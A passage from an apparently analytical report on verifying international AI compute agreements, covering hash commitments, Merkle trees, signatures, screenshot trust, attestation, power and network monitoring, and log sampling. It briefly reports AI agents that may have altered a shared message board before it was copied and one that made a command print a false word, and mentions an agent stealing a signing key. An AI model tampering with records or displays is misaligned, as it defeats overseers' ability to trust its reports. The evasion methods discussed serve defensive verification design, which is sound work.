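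Finally, a hash cannot show that no other file exists. A host with two sets of records can hash only the set it wants inspectors to see. Philippe, Glaser and Felten address this by requiring an entry for every place where something could be. They mark 151,200 points on a map of North Korea, roughly a mile apart, and the state commits to an entry for each point, even if the entry is blank. If the United States suspects a site, it names the coordinates, and North Korea has to show whether it declared anything there. If it did not, inspectors visit the site.

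A rule could require a data centre to keep one log entry per chip per hour, including idle hours, though nobody appears to have agreed to such a rule. With 10,000 chips, a 30-day month would need 7.2 million entries. An inspector who saw a particular chip working at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday could ask for that entry, and the host could not reply that the log skipped the hour. The log would still not cover chips in a building that the host never declared.

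### Before or after the inspectors choose

Suppose a host keeps a log for each day, and the inspectors ask for the one from 9 June. The host takes an hour to fetch it, then hashes it in front of them. Somebody could have edited the log during that hour, and the hash would match the edited version. If the hash still matches later, that shows only that nobody has changed the file since it was hashed.

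The host can rule out that suspicion by handing over the hashes of all 365 logs before the inspectors choose which to check. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the host can no longer swap a file without the inspectors noticing. Suppose 10 of the logs record a banned training run, and the inspectors pick 20 logs at random. Without a commitment, the host can wait and doctor only the bad logs they picked, usually one or none. If the host has committed to accurate logs, the inspectors have about a 43% chance of finding at least one of the ten, or about 84% if they pick 60 logs.

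The host could instead forge all ten logs before committing to them. That is harder, because it has to make every forgery agree with the power readings and invoices without knowing which days the inspectors will check. If the host had to hand over a hash every evening, it would have only a few hours for each forgery.

The investigation at OpenAI had a similar gap. A hash of the company's copy of the agents' message board could have shown that nobody altered the copy after it was hashed, but it could not have ruled out that the agents changed the board before it was copied.

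Hashes can also help inspectors pick records without reading them. Baker and colleagues consider a rule under which a company stores only the records whose hashes fall in a certain range. The company can cheat this seemingly random selection by making tiny changes to a record and hashing it again. If the range covers one hash in a thousand, getting a harmless record selected takes about a thousand attempts, while a single change will usually exclude a record the company wants to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could instead choose blindly from a list of hashes. Even then, a company that learns the choices while it is still producing records could adjust what it produces next, so the list should be complete before the inspectors start choosing.

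### When somebody can guess the contents

A commitment should keep a file's contents secret as well as fix them. A plain hash keeps the contents secret only if nobody can guess them. Suppose the host commits to a one-line file that gives the number of chips on a government project, and everyone knows the number is between 0 and 9,999. An inspector can generate all 10,000 possible files on a laptop, hash each one and find the match in less than a second.

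The remedy is for the host to add a secret random value, say 32 bytes long, to the file before hashing it. An inspector would then have to guess the random value too, which is infeasible. To open the commitment, the host hands over the file and the random value, and the inspectors hash them together. The host cannot cheat by inventing a different random value, because it would need another combination with the same hash. Each file needs its own random value, because if several files shared one, opening any of them would let the inspectors start guessing the others.

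Philippe and colleagues also add a random value that the inspectors supply. Nobody could have known this value before the inspectors issued it, so a commitment that contains it must have been made afterward. Without it, the host could hand over a hash it had prepared months earlier, and the inspectors could not tell.

The scheme also lets a state reveal an entry in stages. The outer message gives the site's type and location and the hash of an inner message, which lists the warheads and nuclear material there. The state can open the outer message early and the inner one just before an inspection. An AI company could likewise reveal when a job ran and how many chips it used, but keep the customer's name hidden unless the inspectors showed they needed it.

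Large files are usually impossible to guess, but if a company runs a publicly available model, anybody can download it, hash it and recognise the result. A company that wants to hide which public model it uses therefore needs to include a random value in the hash, while a company that wants to prove it uses an approved public model can leave the value out.

### Checking one line in a million

If the host hashes a whole log as one file, the inspectors need the whole log to check the hash. A Merkle tree lets them check one line on its own. The computer hashes every line, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, called the root, remains. The host gives the inspectors only the root.

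A log might have four lines, A, B, C and D. The computer hashes each line, combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another, then hashes those two together to get the root. The host can later prove that line C was in the log by giving the inspectors line C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The inspectors hash C, join the result to the hash of D and hash again, then join that to the combined hash of A and B and hash once more. If the result matches the root they already hold, line C was in the log when the host committed to it.

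The same method works for a log of 1,048,576 lines. That number is 2^20, so the computer has to halve the list 20 times to reach the root, and the inspectors need one hash from each level:

| Lines in the log | Hashes needed to check one line | Size of those hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 960 bytes |

The host also hands over the line itself and its random value. At 200 bytes a line, the full log of 1,048,576 lines would be about 210 megabytes, and nearly all of it can stay private.

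Each hash joins from the left or the right, and the sequence of sides gives the line's position in the log, so the host cannot pass off line 12 as line 900,000. Every line needs its own random value because one of the 20 hashes belongs to the neighbouring line. Without that value, inspectors could guess the neighbouring line's text if it were predictable, such as a record that a job finished without errors at a certain minute.

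A host that deleted lines before building the tree could still prove that every remaining line is in it. The tree also does not show which lines the inspectors should ask for.

### Who supplied the hash, and when

A hash does not identify the person or state that supplied it, but a digital signature does. The signer has two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps one secret and publishes the other. The signer's computer uses the secret key to sign the hash, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Under a treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state would be the natural signer, since it would hold the duties under the treaty.

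Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state sign a new commitment for each period and include in it the hash of the previous signed commitment. A state that wanted to change its March commitment would then also have to change those for April and May, and the inspectors would already hold the signed originals.

A signature shows that somebody used the secret key, but that could be a thief, or an AI agent that had broken into the computer where the key was stored. The host would do better to keep the key on a separate device that needs a person to operate it.

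A signature also does not prove when the signer made it. The date a computer attaches to a file is weak evidence. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) warns that the clock may be wrong or an attacker may have changed the recorded time. A trusted timestamp is stronger evidence. To get one, the host sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the current time and signs the two together without seeing the file.

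The timestamp shows that the hash existed by a certain time, and the inspectors' random value shows that the host computed it after they issued that value. If they issue the value at 09:00 and the timestamp is 09:20, the host computed the hash during those 20 minutes, but the hashed data could be much older.

Rival governments might not trust the same timestamp service. They could each use their own, or the inspector and the escort could sign a sheet of paper with the hash and the time on it. Paper would also be useful if someone built a quantum computer powerful enough to forge the digital signatures most common today. On 27 October 2026, NIST published a report on moving to methods that resist such attacks, according to its *News & Updates*. A treaty would also need its own rules on signing times, because NIST withdrew its recommendation on the timeliness of digital signatures in 2025,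 according to a newsletter from the security consultancy Corsec (2025).

### How forensic investigators copy files

Investigators of computer crime already use hashes to show that a copy is faithful. The NIST guide tells them to hash the original disk, copy it, hash the copy, and then hash the original again. If all three hashes match, the copy is exact and the copying did not alter the original. Investigators can also use a write-blocker, a device or program that stops their computer from changing the disk.

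The guide also asks for a record of each tool used and of everyone who has had custody of the evidence. Investigators should print the hashes or store them on media that nobody can overwrite, because a person who can change a file may also be able to change a hash stored next to it.

Copying data from a working data centre is harder than copying a seized laptop. The guide advises against copying a whole device bit by bit while it is in use, because its contents keep changing and investigators cannot validate the copy. Individual files are easier, though they too can change during copying. Inspectors should therefore ask for files that the system has finished writing, such as yesterday's log. If they need today's log, the host could close the current file, start a new one, and hash the closed one.

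The guide's choice of hash is more outdated than its procedure. The guide tells US agencies to use SHA-1, an older method, and wrongly gives the length of its hash as 128 bits. The correct length is 160. Researchers have since produced two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. In 2023 NIST decided to revise its hash standard, and the changes in its decision notice include removing SHA-1. NIST's news page lists no replacement for the guide or the standard between late July and early November 2026.

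The weakness in SHA-1 is especially serious for inspections, because the host writes its own files and can prepare two different files with the same hash in advance. A thief whose laptop the police seize has usually not done this. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side propose a hash method it trusts and that they combine the two so the result is secure if either one is. The United States might propose SHA-256 and China its own standard, SM3. If either side later doubted the combination, the host could make new commitments with a better one.

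The main international standard on collecting digital evidence is ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), which also aims to help countries exchange such evidence. It would give inspectors and hosts a common vocabulary, but according to the website ISO27001security, it does not require any particular tool or method. A treaty that only cited the standard would therefore leave the two sides to argue at the site about which program to run. The American committee INCITS reaffirmed its identical version in 2024, and the British standards body, BSI, lists its own as "Current, Under Review".

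### A rule for inspections

No treaty has a rule on hashing files at AI facilities. Paragraph 48 and forensic practice together suggest one:

| Question | Suggested rule | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Who computes the hash? | The host's staff, at the inspectors' request | Inspectors operating the host's systems |
| With whose tool? | Each side's own program, on a computer that both have examined | A rigged program giving a false hash |
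| Who witnesses it? | An inspector and an escort, who both sign a sheet with the hash, file name, file size, time and program versions | A later dispute about which file it was |
| Who keeps what? | Each side keeps a signed sheet, and the host keeps the file and its random value | A confidential file leaving the site |

Choosing the program that computes the hash is the hardest part. The inspectors have reason to distrust the host's program, which might display a hash prepared in advance, while the host may fear that the inspectors' program will copy its files. Both risks are smaller if the host's staff run both programs on a computer that has no network connection and stays at the site afterwards. The programs should give the same 64 characters, so a false hash from one of them would show up as a mismatch.

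Baker and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for a related purpose, letting a company's employees check whether its declarations are true. The company would load the information onto a personal computer and guard it, and the inspectors could extract only a hash to compare with what the company had declared elsewhere.

Hashing a two-terabyte file at one gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes, a small part of the inspection. The witnesses should compare all 64 characters of the hash, because a host that knew they checked only the first eight could alter the file and then make trivial changes until those eight matched the original hash. That takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which a modern graphics card can make in seconds if the changes are at the end of the file.

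For a file that bears on an open question, the host should also put a copy and its random value in the jointly sealed container. If the host later produces a file that doesn't match the recorded hash, the inspectors can hash the sealed copy. If the sealed copy matches, they can compare the two versions and see what changed. Without a sealed copy, they know only that the file is different, which a failing disk could explain.

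A host might also say it has lost the file or the random value. Inspectors should record this the same way as a refused photograph, because otherwise a host could easily escape an awkward commitment by losing either one.

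## How could inspectors trust a screenshot or a configuration snapshot?

A hash can show that nobody has changed a job list since the host handed it over, but not that the list was accurate to begin with. Inspectors also need a reason to believe the list when it first appears on a screen.

Suppose a future treaty obliges states to declare what their large computing clusters are doing. One state declares a cluster of 8,000 AI chips in 1,000 servers, with 6,000 chips answering chatbot users, 1,600 training a weather-forecasting model and 400 idle. In fact, 800 of the chips declared as answering chatbot users are training an undeclared language model. Inspectors want to compare the declaration with the list of running jobs in the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. Each line of the list gives a job's number, name, customer, servers and start time.

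### Applying the photograph rule

A configuration snapshot lists how a system is set up at one moment. No treaty covers these snapshots, but inspectors could borrow the terms of paragraph 48, the chemical weapons rule on photographs.

The inspectors would start with a request, and its wording would matter even more than it does for a tank. An administrator can set some schedulers to show ordinary users only their own jobs, so a request for "the job list" might produce a truthful page that lists only three jobs. The team leader should ask for every customer's jobs, as an administrator sees them, and specify which columns to show.

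The host's staff would then capture the list. This keeps inspectors out of files they have no reason to see, and nobody can blame them for a mistyped command that cancels a customer's job. A photograph of the monitor taken with the inspectors' camera records what they saw. A screenshot is a file made by the host's computer, so it could differ from the monitor. An exported text file has the same weakness, but it can hold hundreds of lines for the inspectors to sort and add up. It seems best to ask for the text file and photograph a few screens to compare with it.

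The inspectors would judge whether the result matches their request. The chips assigned to jobs and the idle chips should total 8,000. If they total 7,900, or the last page is missing, the host has to repeat the capture. A second capture is useful even when nothing is wrong, because a live list changes. Ten minutes later, every job still running should have run for ten minutes longer, and some short jobs should have finished.

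Each side would keep a copy of the file and a signed record of its hash, which would expose any later change.

### Why repeating the capture may repeat the deception

At a chemical plant, the inspector can walk round a steel vessel and compare it with the photograph. The host would struggle to stage a different vessel within an hour, because that would mean cutting pipes and faking years of rust. A monitor shows whatever the software sends it, and the inspector cannot physically examine the software.

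A programmer could replace the command that lists the jobs with a short program of the same name. It would read the true list, rename the undeclared training job "chatbot" and leave everything else unchanged. The total would still be 8,000, and the running times would still advance. The engineer at the keyboard might not know about the replacement. Every photograph would accurately show the false list on the monitor. One of the OpenAI agents that METR studied did something similar on a small scale, by making a command print a different word.

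The host may not need to rig the display. Staff could falsely name the job "chatbot" when they start it, and a scheduler that works correctly would then show that name. Making the display trustworthy wouldn't prevent false labels, so inspectors need some protection against both.

### How nuclear inspectors authenticate pictures

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Its cameras watch spent fuel ponds and other places for months with no inspector present. The IAEA defines authentication measures as those that assure it that information is genuine and comes from a particular piece of equipment.

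A safeguards camera signs its pictures close to the sensor, so an inspector can later check which camera took them and whether anybody has changed them. According to the IAEA, current cameras keep the optical sensor and critical electronics in a sealed core that reveals tampering, and they protect the data with three layers of cryptographic protection. Signed pictures can travel over unguarded cables. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008) report in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* that in at least one installation, signed data crosses the host country's network and is stored on its computers.

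The signature does not prove that the scene in front of the lens is real. If somebody puts a photograph of the pond there, the camera will sign a picture of the photograph. A signed screenshot of a rigged list has the same flaw.

In *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a 2014 IAEA symposium paper, Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues suggest guarding against faked scenes by changing the real scene in a way that only the inspector can predict. A lamp beside the camera would shine spots of light that vary randomly in colour, brightness or timing, and software would look for the same changes in the pictures. In their test, a blue spot on a toolbox was visible even in a brightly lit room, though they had not yet automated the detection. They see limited value in putting a clock in the scene, because its owner can set it to any time. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and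 Equipment* (2011) lists a laser range finder, then under development, as another way to counter faked scenes.

Inspectors at the cluster could do the equivalent with a marker job. The team leader rolls dice to choose a job name, such as "40617", and a server. She asks the engineer to start a harmless job on that server under that name, then checks that it appears in the list. The test uses a few of the host's chips for a few minutes. It would expose a recorded or prepared list, but not the renaming program, which reports every real job correctly except the one it disguises.

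### Choosing the moment and the machine

The inspectors can make deception harder by choosing which servers to examine. They pick 20 of the 1,000 at random, go to each with an escort, and ask an engineer to plug in a keyboard and monitor and list the running programs. The undeclared job uses 100 servers, so a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 40 about a 99% chance. The host would now have to rig software on its servers as well as on the scheduler.

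Inspectors have to read a server's screen soon after choosing the server, or the host could stop the job first. When the IAEA sets a camera to take pictures at fixed intervals, it makes the intervals much shorter than the least time somebody would need to remove the material. Similarly, the team leader should name a server only when she is standing near it.

At ten minutes each, 20 servers would take an engineer and an escort more than three hours. That is a modest amount of time, but the host can avoid detection more simply by pausing the undeclared training before the inspectors arrive and resuming it after they leave. A snapshot cannot show this, so inspectors would need either to give very short notice or to see records from earlier days.

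### Typing the query while inspectors watch

The inspectors can also decide on the spot what the engineer types. They might ask which jobs use server 417, how many have started since Sunday, or which customer has the most chips. A prepared page could not cover all these questions, but the renaming program could, because it works from the true list.

To make the display harder to rig, the engineer could use a computer that both sides have examined, connected directly to the scheduler's records. This would bypass the host's commands, so the host would have to falsify the underlying records to deceive the inspectors.

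This is harder and riskier than taking a photograph. The team needs someone who knows the scheduler well enough to notice when an engineer types a narrower query than the team requested. The host has to connect an unfamiliar computer to a valuable network, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification devices could have hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. The host also learns from each question what the inspectors suspect.

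### Reading the same fact by a second route

Inspectors need evidence from outside the scheduler to detect a false label. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a likely diversion path with two devices, such as a seal and a camera, so that no single trick or fault can defeat both. At the cluster, the second device could be an electricity meter.

A busy server draws far more power than an idle one, so meters would quickly show whether the 400 idle chips were idle. Meters would be less useful for detecting the undeclared training, because answering chatbot users also keeps chips busy. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing finer details, such as how a chip's power draw changes over time, with what the declared job should produce, but this analysis is still an unsolved problem. They estimate that keeping the margin of error small could require a sensor for every data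 centre chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Even a small margin of error leaves room for undeclared work. If inspectors cannot account for 2% of the cluster, that is 160 chips, or about 115,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. The host would have to show that this is too little computing for a breach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls that argument non-trivial for most methods of telling what chips are doing.

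Network traffic is a better test here, because a chatbot has to send its answers out of the building, while a training job may send almost nothing for weeks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the data and sends the inspectors only the hashes, while the host stores the data. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the host sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks the result. If the host has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

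Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Simple optical splitters copy the light in the cable, so the host can see exactly which hashes leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about a few months' salary for a few engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. The host would also have to store everything the device hashed for as long as the agreement required.

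The device is meant to stop the results of an undeclared job from leaving unnoticed through those cables. It would not stop the job from running, and somebody would still have to watch for hidden transmitters and for staff carrying out disks. The rerunning also depends on work outside the proposal, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a data centre that all parties trust "a tall order".

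Inspectors could interview staff much sooner. An inspector might ask the engineer on duty, away from the manager, which servers are training models. Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple and well established, but interviews are less useful if the people who know about a breach can lie convincingly.

### Sharing equipment with the host

If inspectors leave sensors at the cluster, both sides may want to use the readings. The IAEA allows this at some nuclear plants under joint use arrangements. According to *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), shared equipment can save the agency money and reduce the burden on the plant, but it can also make the agency's conclusions seem less independent and help a dishonest operator learn how to defeat the equipment.

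The IAEA keeps shared equipment under seal, and the operator may not touch it unless the agency is present. Only the IAEA installs software updates. Before approving a device, the agency commissions a study of how the operator could defeat it with the state's help. Tolk and Zendel acknowledge that partners often ask why the agency doesn't trust them, and reply that the trust these partners want would often let them alter the equipment or the data.

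These rules would be expensive at a data centre, where operators often change software and replace failed parts. A sealed sensor that only an inspector may repair could stay broken for weeks. Adding protection late is also costly. Tolk and colleagues describe a nuclear facility that had to install several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit because its builders had left the sensor cables unprotected. In return, reliable data makes it less likely that an error will put an honest operator under suspicion.

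The IAEA also withholds shared readings until the operator has made its declaration, because an operator who knew the measurement errors could adjust its figures to fit within them. Similarly, the cluster's host should hand over its job list before it sees the power readings. Each side would still get a copy of everything, but the host would get some of its copies later.

Tolk and Zendel note that the IAEA may use data from an operator's own untrusted equipment to check for consistency. A screenshot from the host's computer deserves about the same weight. It can expose a contradiction, but inspectors should not base a conclusion on it alone.

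### Hardware that reports which software it runs

Some processors can prove to an outsider what software they loaded, a process called remote attestation. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields a computation from the rest of the machine. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the processor signs a report on its state with a key derived from a secret in the hardware. The report includes a measurement, in effect a hash of the software loaded at launch. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and compare the measurement with the one they expect. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends the protection to its AI chips, so a user can check the main processor and the AI chip together.

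The two sides could examine the scheduler's code in advance and agree on its measurement. During the inspection, the processor would sign the measurement together with a random value from the inspectors, so the host could not reuse an old report. The scheduler would sign the job list, and the inspectors would check it on a computer that both sides had examined. This would make a rigged display much harder to produce, but the host would have to run the agreed version, and the two sides would have to examine every update.

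Attestation would not detect a false label, because the agreed scheduler would still list whatever name staff had given a job. The measurement is also taken when the software starts, so it would not by itself reveal that somebody had later exploited a flaw in the running program.

The inspectors also have to trust the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would probably have to rely on an American company's keys, and an American inspector in China might have to rely on a Chinese company's. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to verify that a chip was designed and made honestly. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

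Physical attacks are an even greater problem, because the host owns the building. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the designers of these environments aimed to stop hostile software and have tended to sacrifice protection against physical attacks for speed. Customers who rent chips therefore have to trust the cloud company to guard the machines, but in an inspection, the company guarding the machines is the one under suspicion.

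Recent research mostly leaves out physical attacks on the chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, excludes attackers who open a chip's package to probe its connections. *PAL*M* (2026), a method of attesting facts about large AI models, assumes that the NVIDIA chip is trustworthy and excludes attackers who swap one chip for another. These are reasonable limits for research on cloud computing, but a state hiding a training run could try either attack. *TEE Anchor* proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the hardware's report to reduce the risk of physical attacks. At an inspection, this would help only if both sides trusted the organisation.

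Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. A genuine server running the agreed software in another building could respond in place of the one in front of the inspectors. They could test for this easily by asking the engineer to unplug the network cables from the server in front of them and checking that the responses stop. The test would interrupt the scheduler for a minute or so, and the host might reasonably ask to do it at a quiet hour.

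With these limits, attestation in 2026 is a useful addition to random choice and outside sensors, but not a replacement for them.

### What the host could cover, and what it would owe

A host with secrets on its screens will sometimes refuse a capture or ask to mask part of it. Logging off computers is an accepted form of managed access at a chemical plant, where inspectors can usually still look at the pipes, tanks and stocks. At an AI cluster, the job list is the evidence, so logging off removes it. The IAEA treats darkness as a similar loss of evidence. Its cameras cannot give conclusive records without light, so it developed battery-powered lamps as a backup.

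A future agreement could therefore keep masking but make the host explain each mask in writing and offer something in its place. These terms are an inference from the chemical rules:

| On the screen | What the host may mask | What it must explain in writing | What it owes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, servers and start times | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Customer names | The names, using the same code for a customer every time | Why the names are confidential | The key to the codes, in the jointly sealed container |
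| Job names and settings | Anything that would reveal a method or product | What kind of work each masked job does | Traffic or power readings for the jobs that inspectors pick |
| A secret government job | Its name and purpose | The reason, signed by the state and not the company | Proof that the job uses only the servers listed for it |
| The whole display | Everything, but only during an emergency that threatens the cluster | The emergency, and when the display went off and came back | The same list as soon as it is over, with power readings for the gap |

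Chip counts have to stay visible because the inspectors cannot check the total without them. One code per customer lets the inspectors see that five small jobs belong to the same customer and may be parts of one large job.

A masking program that blanks out a column could also delete a line, so one inspector should see the full list first and confirm that the masked copy has the same number of lines and the same total. The host could then put the full list in the jointly sealed container, and the inspectors would take away the masked copy and the hashes of both.

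A host cannot reveal what a job does if the customer runs it in a trusted execution environment that the host's software cannot read. The host should then state this in writing, report the job's size and duration, and ask the customer to explain the job's purpose. If the customer refuses, the inspectors can record the chips running the job as unverified.

Suppose the host at the cluster logs off the console at 14:10, citing customer secrecy, and restores it at 14:50. The inspectors should record a refusal, because secrecy would have justified masking the names but not logging off. If the power readings show 100 servers going idle at 14:12 and getting busy again at 14:48, the inspectors have good reason to ask what was running on them. If the readings stayed level, the host probably didn't stop a job to hide it, but the restored list could still contain a false label.

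## Who would choose, redact and keep excerpts from an AI company's logs?

A host can pause an undeclared training run before inspectors arrive so that its screens show no sign of the run. Logs from earlier weeks may still show it, because computer systems record their own activity. But a large cluster's logs can contain millions of lines, so inspectors would take away excerpts at most. A genuine excerpt can still mislead them if the host leaves out the period when the run took place.

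No treaty covers excerpts from an AI company's logs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors at data centres analyse chips' activity logs and examine records of large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a similar check on a sample of chips.

### What each log could give away

| Log | What inspectors could learn | What a leak could reveal |
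|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Which servers ran which job, for whom and for how long | Customers' names and the size of unannounced projects |
| Access | Who opened which files and systems, and when | Accounts with wide powers and systems that nobody watches |
| Training runs | How much computing a model took and what data went into it | Training methods that a competitor could copy |
| Model use | Which model answered, how often and what users asked | Users' private questions and companies' documents |

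Inspectors should start with the job log, since they can compare it with the state's declaration and it probably holds the fewest secrets. The access log could show that somebody edited the job records the night before the inspection, but it is more sensitive because a thief could use it to find out which accounts can open the company's most valuable model.

The log of model use contains confidential information from people who are not party to the agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that it may include medical data or a state's classified intelligence, and that merely storing it could conflict with data protection rules. Some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data kept, which leaves inspectors with no record of that use to examine.

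Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own logs and submit them on request. Small customers could vouch for their own use, because hiding a large violation among them would require an impractical number of people to cooperate. This exemption could miss some violations, since a small customer might not notice if the company served a smaller model than the one it declared, which would free chips for another use.

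*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a method for auditing AI services in which the company records the model's intermediate results for each answer, immediately gives the user a commitment to them, and deletes them after a set time if nobody asks for an audit. Even the largest openly available models need only about a kilobyte of storage per token (a word or part of a word), so a service producing a billion tokens a day would store about a terabyte a day.

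The auditor in this scheme sends random questions while posing as an ordinary user, so the company cannot give the auditor special treatment. Inspectors could do the same, because their own test questions would contain no customer's secrets. They would learn which model answered, but not what other people used it for.

### Why the inspectors should choose

Suppose the inspectors at the 8,000-chip cluster ask for the job log of a typical week, and the host picks a week when it had paused the undeclared training. Every line is true, but the log doesn't show the training. Inspectors can reject a photograph that leaves out a valve because they can see the valve themselves, but they cannot see what a log excerpt leaves out. They should therefore name the exact hours and servers, and the host's staff should only extract those lines. OpenAI's first set of transcripts for METR and Redwood had the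 same weakness, because its staff had selected them.

The host should commit to the whole log before the inspectors choose which hours to see, or it could doctor those hours. Baker and colleagues propose blind sampling from a list of hashes, which covers part of this rule. The rest is an inference from chemical inspections, where inspectors choose what to inspect.

A host may still worry that inspectors are using their choices to follow one customer's business. A random draw would answer that worry, but neither side would want the other to control it. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol to generate shared random numbers for their gateway device. Each side's machine commits to a number, both machines reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two. Neither side can steer the result, because each must fix its number before seeing the other's. Inspectors and hosts could draw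 log blocks the same way, although Cankaya and colleagues do not propose this use.

Inspectors also need to choose some log blocks themselves, such as those from an hour when metered electricity use jumped. They should count these separately, because sampling statistics apply only to blocks drawn at random.

### How many blocks to check

Suppose the host's log has 10,000 hourly blocks, which cover almost 14 months, and the host altered 100 of them before committing to the log. Inspectors who draw 300 blocks at random have about a 95% chance of drawing at least one altered block. The first block has a 9,900 in 10,000 chance of being unaltered. If it is unaltered, the second has a 9,899 in 9,999 chance, and so on. Multiplying the 300 fractions gives about 4.7%, which is the chance that every block drawn is unaltered.

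Computer scientists use the same calculation to test whether a cloud storage company still holds a customer's file. *A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability* (2012) cites figures from Ateniese and colleagues showing that if 1% of the company's answers would be wrong, 300 challenges have a 95% chance of finding an error and 460 have a 99% chance. The total size hardly matters, so a log of a million blocks with 1% altered would also need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding an error.

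The share of altered blocks matters a great deal:

| Altered blocks out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 random checks include one | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 100 | 95% | About 290 |
| 720 (a 30-day month) | Over 99.9% | About 40 |

Sampling is therefore good at detecting a large training run, which takes weeks or months, and poor at detecting anything brief. Somebody could copy a model's files out of the building in an hour, and 300 random checks would probably miss the access log entry recording it. The host's staff could instead run an agreed search over every block of that log, for example to list all accounts that opened the model's files. They would run it on a copy whose hash matches the commitment. This too is an inference.

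These figures hold only if a check exposes every altered block the inspectors draw. 300 checks find an altered block about 78% of the time if each check works half the time, and about 26% of the time if each works one time in ten. Reading a block is a weak check, because a competent forger leaves no obvious mistakes. Inspectors have to compare the block with something else, such as the customer's invoice, the access log or the power drawn in that hour.

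For training and model use, inspectors can repeat the computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol in which a customer reruns recorded blocks of an AI company's work inside protected hardware and compares the results with the company's records, allowing for small rounding differences. The rerun tests whether the recorded work produces the recorded result, which a matching hash cannot show. Baker and colleagues warn that a host might still fake results it never computed, and inspectors would need further tests to detect this.

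Checking 300 blocks at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, so a program would have to do most of the comparison in a 24-hour inspection.

### Meters that the host does not control

Staff might have replaced the records of a month of undeclared training with invented chatbot traffic before committing to the log's hashes, in which case every block would match its hash. A server with logging switched off would have no blocks to draw. Measurements from outside the host's computers could help with both problems.

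*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested whether one electricity meter for a whole site could detect training. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between intense computing and communication, which uses less power, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips answering users' questions don't produce this rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

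Slow components and temperature make the training rhythm drift, so Kimpson and colleagues used a sonar method for tracking drifting signals. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

They also simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, hiding the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs hidden this way. In small training experiments, an operator hiding the rhythm needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

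These figures would be much less reassuring at the 8,000-chip cluster. In the simulation, the hidden run accounts for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, while the undeclared job at the cluster uses 10% of the chips. The cluster also trains a declared weather model on 1,600 chips, which would produce its own power cycle. A single meter at the building's entrance might therefore detect the declared training. Meters on individual racks would give clearer results, because inspectors could check the racks logged as serving chatbot users. No one has yet tested the method in a real data centre, and other loads with a similar cycle can trigger false detections.

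In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces of the power drawn by a single NVIDIA H200 chip. They told training apart from other work with 97% accuracy, on models that were new to their software. They then tried four ways to disguise training as chatbot use. A detector prepared for other disguises but not the one being tested caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four. Their probe took ten million readings a second, which would be a heavy burden on a site with thousands of chips.

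Power and network readings are more useful if inspectors know what normal work looks like at the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a host can probably fake these patterns if inspectors have only limited access. It proposes that the operator run its usual permitted jobs while an inspector has temporary access to the code, and that the readings from those jobs serve as a baseline. If later readings drift from the baseline, the inspector would look at the code again.

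Network traffic can reveal a hidden job when the job's results leave the building, but the host might hide those results inside ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, because inspectors rerunning the work have to tolerate small differences. In their worst case, 200,000 chips answering users at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the reruns exact would largely prevent this.

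### How the European Commission copies a company's files

The closest working procedure for copying digital records is the one the European Commission uses when it inspects companies it suspects of breaking competition law. Its inspectors usually arrive unannounced. The Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024) describes what companies can expect.

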